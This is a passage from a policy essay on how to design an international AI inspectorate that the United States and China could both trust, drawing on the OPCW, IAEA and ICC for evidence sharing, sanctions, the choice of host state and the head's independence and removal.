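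An accused government would certainly quote any dissent. It might also place a loyal inspector on the staff to object to every finding against it. Outside reviewers could expose weak objections, but both powers would have to trust them with secrets, and there may not be many such people. Recording dissent about the Douma report would at least have looked less like concealment, but nobody can say whether it would have increased trust in the report or only started the argument earlier.

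### Evidence that both powers can check

A government finds it harder to reject evidence that it helped produce. Russia's doubts about the samples from Khan Shaykhun, for example, carried less weight because the Syrian government's own samples matched them.

For AI, inspectors could install meters at a data centre and give identical sealed copies of their records to the company, its government and the other power. If Washington later accused Beijing of an illegal training run, all sides could compare their copies. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would go further by giving both powers everything the inspectorate learned.

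Companies would object to sharing so much. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). AI companies have at least as much to protect. Electricity records and chip counts reveal less than a model's code, so inspectors should rely on them wherever they can settle the question.

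Secret sites are harder, because inspectors usually need a tip from an intelligence service. Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA has benefited from governments' satellite images and documents, including some on Iran's undeclared enrichment. But governments also gave the agency the false documents about uranium from Niger. A simple rule would bar any finding that depends on one government's intelligence unless inspectors have confirmed that intelligence with evidence they can examine themselves.

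This would sometimes let a real violation go unreported for months. The inspectorate would need its own sources, such as commercial satellite images, electricity records and chip makers' sales figures. Otherwise a power could keep it ignorant by sharing nothing, or steer it by sharing selectively. The checks on the Niger documents support the rule, but nobody has tested it on hidden data centres.

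### Sanctions, money and the host state

Sanctions like those on the ICC would be a serious problem for an AI inspectorate, which might depend even more than the court does on American chips, cloud services and software. Temporary exemptions do not remove the pressure. The State Department said it could adjust the court's 180-day licence "in response to the success or failure" of efforts to meet American concerns, according to Steptoe's *Understanding U.S. Sanctions Against The International Criminal Court* (2026).

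One possible defence is the European Union's blocking statute, which can forbid European companies to comply with another country's sanctions. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, called it the "nuclear option" but wanted it ready for quick use, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions* (2026). In early November, Reboul's *The Clock Is Ticking* (2026) urged the European Commission to activate it before the licence expires in April 2027. The European Parliament also backed activating it, by 438 votes to 168, and said that European banks, insurers and digital companies were already cutting off more than the sanctions required, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urged to shield global justice system from rising foreign pressure* (2026).

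On 2 December the EU told the court's members that it was ready to take all necessary measures but announced no specific ones, according to Infobae's *La UE se declara dispuesta a adoptar “todas las medidas necesarias”* (2026). So there is no evidence yet that the statute would protect the court. A bank with large American interests might prefer a European fine to losing access to dollars.

An AI treaty could also automatically suspend the vote of any member that imposed sanctions on the inspectorate or its staff, until the member lifted them. Such a member would be breaking its own promise, unlike the United States, which sanctioned ICC officials but never joined the court. A member could still leave the treaty.

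The host should be neither the United States nor China. A host country can use its control of visas to decide who attends meetings, which is partly why the ICC's members moved their annual meeting out of New York. The Netherlands has experience with inspectors. The chip-machine maker ASML, which is based there, gives the country some bargaining power with both Washington and Beijing, but is also a valuable business for them to threaten. A second office elsewhere, with copies of all the records, would make the choice less risky.

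Members could also pay two years' dues in advance. If OPCW members had done this, the organisation might have avoided, or at least postponed, its pause in operations in December 2026. Legislatures dislike paying early, and a determined government could withhold its dues until the reserve ran out, but the other members would have time to find the money.

### Independence against participation

If an AI inspectorate had enough of these rules, the United States and China might refuse to join. Both countries, along with Russia, have stayed out of the ICC, whose prosecutor has a long term and answers to no great power. The United States is now pressing ICC members to withdraw, and several have begun to do so. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* expects an international AI agency to consist of American allies without China, because of general hostility, American restrictions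 on chip exports and fears of Chinese espionage. China could not dismiss the head of such an agency, but the agency's inspectors could not enter Chinese data centres.

Powerful states can also join an inspectorate and then ignore its findings. Hans Blix and ElBaradei were independent enough to contradict the American case for war in 2003, but the United States invaded Iraq anyway. A head who depended more on Washington might have had more influence there, but only by agreeing with its case for war.

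The OPCW is the best evidence that both powers might accept an AI inspectorate whose head neither can veto, since they accept such a head there. But they had already agreed to give up chemical weapons, and OPCW inspectors seldom threaten anything either government values highly. Both governments see advanced AI as central to their future power, so they would be giving up much more by accepting such a head for an AI inspectorate.

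The strongest reason for the United States and China to accept an independent head is that each should fear the other's influence over the inspectorate. Washington would not trust a clean report on China from somebody Beijing could dismiss, and Beijing would feel the same about a head who needed American support. If each cares more about catching the other than about avoiding embarrassment, both are better off with a head whom neither controls. This argument fails if either plans to cheat, or thinks its own spies can detect cheating well enough.

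If the drafters cannot get every safeguard, they should probably compromise on selection before tenure. Each permanent member had a veto over Blix's appointment, yet he could report freely because no government could easily replace him and he wanted no further job. If the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues dropped the second term, Washington and Beijing would lose little at the start, and the head would benefit a good deal. The case for putting tenure first is inferred from one example, and the split among the permanent members also protected Blix.

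### When the head performs badly

Governments have a legitimate reason to want some control over the head of an inspectorate. A head may waste money, bully staff or miss obvious violations, and the inspectorate's reputation will suffer if nobody can act. According to Prothom Alo, Kyra Wigard, a law professor at Utrecht, told Reuters that removing Khan helped the ICC's credibility by showing that its leaders were accountable. If a treaty allowed dismissal only for grave misconduct, an honest but incompetent head could stay for nine years.

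Members could deal with most management problems without dismissing the head. Outside auditors could publish yearly reports, and if the same faults recurred, members could transfer control of the budget to a deputy. Those measures would have suited the budget problems at Bustani's OPCW. For worse cases, the treaty could make persistent failure to do the job a ground for removal, requiring the same panel and vote as misconduct.

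A government might describe an unwelcome finding as bad management, so the panel should refuse to consider what a head's reports conclude unless there is evidence that the head falsified them. A government that receives an adverse finding could also lose the right to start removal proceedings for a year. Its allies might still file the complaint instead. A head who expected trouble might also rush out a finding to gain protection, so the ban should not apply to complaints filed before the finding.
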